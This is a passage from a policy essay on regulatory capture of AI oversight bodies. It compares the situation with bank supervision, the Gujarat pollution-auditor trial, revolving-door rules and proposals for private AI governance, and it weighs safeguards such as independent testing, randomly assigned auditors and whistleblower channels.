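The most notorious case was at JPMorgan Chase, where in January 2012 a trading unit was over its limit for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank adopted a new model that cut the estimate roughly in half, which ended the breach and left room for larger trades. It reported an average value-at-risk of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter, then returned to the old model in May and corrected the figure to $129 million. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank had told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency about both the breaches and the new model, but the agency did not follow up.

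The closest parallel to AI is that JPMorgan changed its measure of risk while a decision depended on it, and told a regulator that lacked the time or curiosity to ask why. Anthropic's revision of CB-2 followed the same pattern, except that JPMorgan's traders were over their limit and there is no evidence that Anthropic was over its old threshold.

The comparison with bank supervision is imperfect in several ways, some of which leave AI regulators worse off. Banks needed supervisors' approval for their risk models, and supervisors often had staff inside the banks, while American AI regulators have neither power. Bank supervisors could also check a model's predictions against actual losses. If a bank's model is right, losses should exceed its 99% value-at-risk figure on about 2.5 of 250 trading days, and the rules raise the bank's capital requirement when losses exceed it on five or more. Regulators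 can't check forecasts of biological catastrophe this way, because they would have to wait for catastrophes to happen.

Banks also profited more directly from a low estimate. A lower risk weight automatically reduced the capital a bank had to hold, whereas an AI developer that rates its model as less dangerous may still add the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An AI model is also much easier to retest than a loan book. A government institute with access can run its own tests on the same model as often as its resources allow, without having to wait years to see whether borrowers default.

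The Basel Committee's exercise was informative because all 32 banks assessed the same loans. AISI could similarly run different developers' models on the same network and compare the results with each company's own rating. So far it has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models too.

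## Safeguards against capture and what they cost

AISI could check OpenAI's cyber rating because it had the staff, money and access to run its own test. Building that capacity is one safeguard against capture, but the right safeguard depends on how the industry gets its influence. A regulator that can test models can still have a senior official who hopes for a job at a developer, and banning such jobs would not help the regulator judge whether a model is dangerous.

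Moss and Carpenter think American agencies already have more defences than critics notice, such as court review and public comment periods, and that these help explain why convincing cases of strong capture are hard to find. Researchers have rigorously tested few of these defences. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

### Technical staff and testing capacity

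Officials who can check a developer's claims have less need to trust them. In the deference model, though, the public benefits only once the regulator's own estimates are good enough to act on, so a very small budget for making those estimates may have no effect.

The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still receives $10 million a year, while AISI receives roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover AISI's present budget for about two years, or CAISSI's for about 16. The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because it enforces rules as well as studying models. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff,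 including technical specialists, lawyers and economists.

Government pay limits whom the institutes can hire. AISI advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 in 2025, using special allowances on top of civil service salaries. Most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in shares. The institutes have still recruited good people, probably because some researchers care about the work.

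Some evidence suggests that in-house expertise prevents capture. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in the 2014 volume, asked why three American agencies concerned with food, medicines and disease had stayed more independent of industry than the agency that oversees gun dealers. He found that the three had built up their own scientific expertise, which gave them legitimacy and room to act. But four agencies are too few to settle the question, and gun dealers' unusually committed allies in Congress may also explain some of the difference.

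Expanding a government's capacity can make it more dependent on industry. Britain is also spending £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for it. If they provide the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's resources will come from companies whose models may add to biosecurity risks. How much this matters depends on what they supply. The lab might need access to their models anyway, but if the companies paid for staff or equipment, they could later threaten to withdraw that funding.

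HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the wider package as a way to scale up British AI firms and keep the country safe. A government can sensibly want both, but the Minerals Management Service, which had to both encourage and regulate offshore drilling, is a warning against giving one agency both jobs. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, and more technical expertise in campaign groups and government.

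### Auditors the company does not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Private firms audited most of the smaller factories, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

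The system worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the state regulator and 473 factories, about half of which they randomly assigned to new rules:

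1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

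Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

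Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another, because a higher fee without rechecks leaves room for bribes, and rechecks do less good if auditors can still win clients by being lenient. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Illinois's audit rule keeps the main feature that the trial removed, since each large developer must hire its own auditor every year (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

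| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Whether pay can depend on the findings | Yes, in practice | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Other limits | Certification, and no more than three years in a row | Rechecks of 20% of readings | No other financial interest between auditor and developer |

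The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to go easy on the developer. This problem is worse because there are so few developers. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could find another, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI may have only two or three possible clients. The public will also see little of the auditors' work, because developers have to publish only a "high-level summary" of each audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

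The industry can also try to influence the rules about auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that an early version of the Illinois bill was so vague about who could conduct audits that one legislator saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing so. Amendments then set out who could carry out an audit and what it should include, and delayed the requirement from 2027 to 2028. Those who asked for changes included Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI. The amendments fixed a real gap, so the episode is poor evidence of capture. But the law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist for frontier AI, and the companies may help write them.

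A rule closer to the Gujarat trial would charge developers a fee, let a public body assign auditors from an approved list, and have AISI or a similar institute rerun a sample of the tests. New York will charge developers fees to fund its new AI office. Audits would cost more than in Gujarat, where the fee rose by about $420 per audit, partly because there are few qualified AI auditors. Each change of auditor would also give more people access to a company's secrets, and an auditor chosen at random would know less about the company's systems.

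Rechecks would work better for some tests than for others. Two teams can measure the same chimney, and two institutes can run the same model on the same simulated network. But two panels of biologists may honestly disagree about whether a model has sound judgement, and if their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to report what they expected the other panel to say.

### Evaluators inside the company

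Unlike an auditor, the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be at the company all year. They might have noticed much sooner that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for some contractors.

Embedded evaluators may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues, as some bank supervisors did with bank staff. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, although the Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can partly overcome this bias. Embedded evaluators would therefore need an outside employer and fixed terms. If access is voluntary, a developer can also choose lenient evaluators or send critical ones away.

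### Cooling-off periods and conflict rules

A cooling-off period stops officials from working for the companies they oversaw, often for a year or two after they leave. The study of patent examiners gives the best reason for one, since a delay would make the reward for leniency less attractive. A cooling-off period would do little about officials who come from industry and already identify with it. For them, the usual remedies are to sell their shares and to stay out of decisions about their former employer.

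The main drawback of limiting the jobs regulators can take after leaving office is a smaller pool of recruits. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) compared American states with and without such limits. In states with the limits, fewer commissioners went on to private sector jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not have caused all of this, because states that adopt them may differ in other ways.

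The cost could be much higher in AI because developers pay so much more than government. Suppose an evaluator earns £145,000 at AISI, plans to stay three years and could then earn £500,000 at a developer. If a one-year ban makes her spend the next year in another job at her old salary, she loses £355,000. Spread over her three years at AISI, that loss is equivalent to cutting her salary there to about £27,000, and many people would not take the job on those terms.

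A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. It could cover only officials who write rules or could decide whether a company may release a model, and exempt testers, who may be more thorough if they hope to work for a developer.

### Open records, public advocates and dissenters

Records of meetings make one-sided access visible. Gensler could show how lopsided his agency's meetings were only because it kept track of them. A log of meetings published alongside dated drafts would also have helped show who asked for the late changes to SB 53. But disclosure may lead companies to share less about their models, and some conversations will move to places where nobody keeps a log. Disclosure also doesn't give campaign groups the staff to attend more meetings.

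Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather not tell a regulator. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and send summaries to their directors every quarter. Employees can also call a state hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

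Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy, which they called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators and firms often did better by cooperating than by fighting in court, but that this closeness made capture easier. Tripartism gives a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and sue the firm under the same law if the regulator doesn't. A regulator that goes easy on a company then risks exposure. Other groups can compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the industry could lose it.

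The group must also know enough to be useful. Daniel Schwarcz, who studied consumer advocates for the 2014 volume, found that they worked best when they had a clear shared purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. Lack of expertise may not be the main obstacle in AI, since the civil society comments that Tran and colleagues studied were well sourced.

Choosing the group would be difficult, though. Groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about discrimination would want different things, and some safety groups share a major donor who was an early investor in Anthropic. Few groups have the necessary skills, which weakens the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on. Biological threat models also contain information that shouldn't spread, so members would need security checks, which a government can use to exclude its critics.

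Kwak recommends internal "devil's advocates", officials assigned to argue the other side. For example, an agency could require one to argue that a new model has crossed a danger threshold before accepting the developer's view that it hasn't. This safeguard is cheap but probably weak. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing the part. Hiring people with different views may therefore work better than assigning the role. Kwak also suggests academic advisory boards, but Carpenter warns in ProMarket that universities themselves increasingly depend on corporate money.

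### Checks from other institutions

Legislatures can also divide power between regulators, so that a company has to win over several of them. Moss and Carpenter contrast this idea, which comes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, with McCarty's work on complexity. If officials already know too little, splitting them between agencies leaves each agency knowing even less. In AI, because of state laws, a company that persuades federal officials still has to deal with California, but if CAISI had to share its $10 million with a second testing centre, neither could do much. Companies would also face overlapping rules, which burden smaller developers most.

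Courts can strike down a decision that lacks evidence or logic, but Elizabeth Magill, in the same volume, points out that they can act only after an agency has made a rule and someone with the right to sue has brought a case. That makes them a poor defence against corrosive capture, where the harm often comes from an agency's failure to make a rule. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz therefore want the White House office that reviews American regulations to examine agencies' failures to act as well. They argue that an office covering every industry is harder for any one of them to capture. Their proposal can't help much with AI until Congress gives some agency a duty to act on it. It also relies on the White House, and critics of CAISI's informal reporting line worry about influence from there.

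Press coverage can break a deadlock. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national reporting on contamination at Love Canal in New York State. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that American mine safety officials became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. But the public often has to wait for something to go wrong.

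### Whether capture is a reason to have no regulator

Some people conclude instead from the difficulty of preventing capture that governments shouldn't create a central AI regulator at all. Dean Ball argues this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He worries that officials might defer to developers, and that a single agency would give groups whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and media companies, one place to obtain restrictions. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly because the choices are political. He adds that Congress underfunds agencies even when both parties support their work, as it has with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips.

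Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers who chose to join one and accept yearly audits could not be sued for harm caused by users who misused their models. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection.

His prediction about funding fits CAISI well, but AISI's growing budget shows that underfunding isn't inevitable. His own scheme is also vulnerable to capture, because developers choose their certifier, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The threat of revoking a certifier's licence may not prevent this. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection from lawsuits would cost it $1 billion. If the yearly chance of revocation is 1%, the expected loss is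 only $10 million, so the developer does better with the lenient certifier. At 5%, the expected loss is $50 million, and a strict certifier is the better choice. To make the threat credible, the commission would have to be willing to penalise several leading companies at once, and they would all lobby against it.

The more general reply to Ball is that if industry influence is a reason not to have a regulator, it is also a reason to distrust legislatures, which have weakened AI bills at companies' request, and an even stronger reason to distrust an industry that regulates itself. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. The former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally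 binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

This reply can also go too far, because a missing rule isn't proof of capture. Legislators may have thought a bill would do more harm than good. Ball also observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. But if he is right, a captured AI regulator would mostly be too lenient, and a lenient regulator is usually no worse than none, unless it replaces stronger state laws or people wrongly rely on its approval.

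*Law Proofing the Future* objects more narrowly that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may expose the public to capture because they must rely on the dominant companies for expertise. That is a good reason to be careful about permanent rules, but delay helps only if officials use the time to build their own expertise. A law could also require regular reviews. Livermore and Revesz favour reviewing old rules partly because a company would then have to win repeatedly, which makes capture more expensive.

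Ball's concern that lawyers, schools and media companies could push a regulator to block useful products is harder to answer, but his own scheme includes a remedy. The law would limit his commission mainly to preventing physical harm and loss of property, and would bar it from considering anything else. Congress could put the same limit on a public agency.
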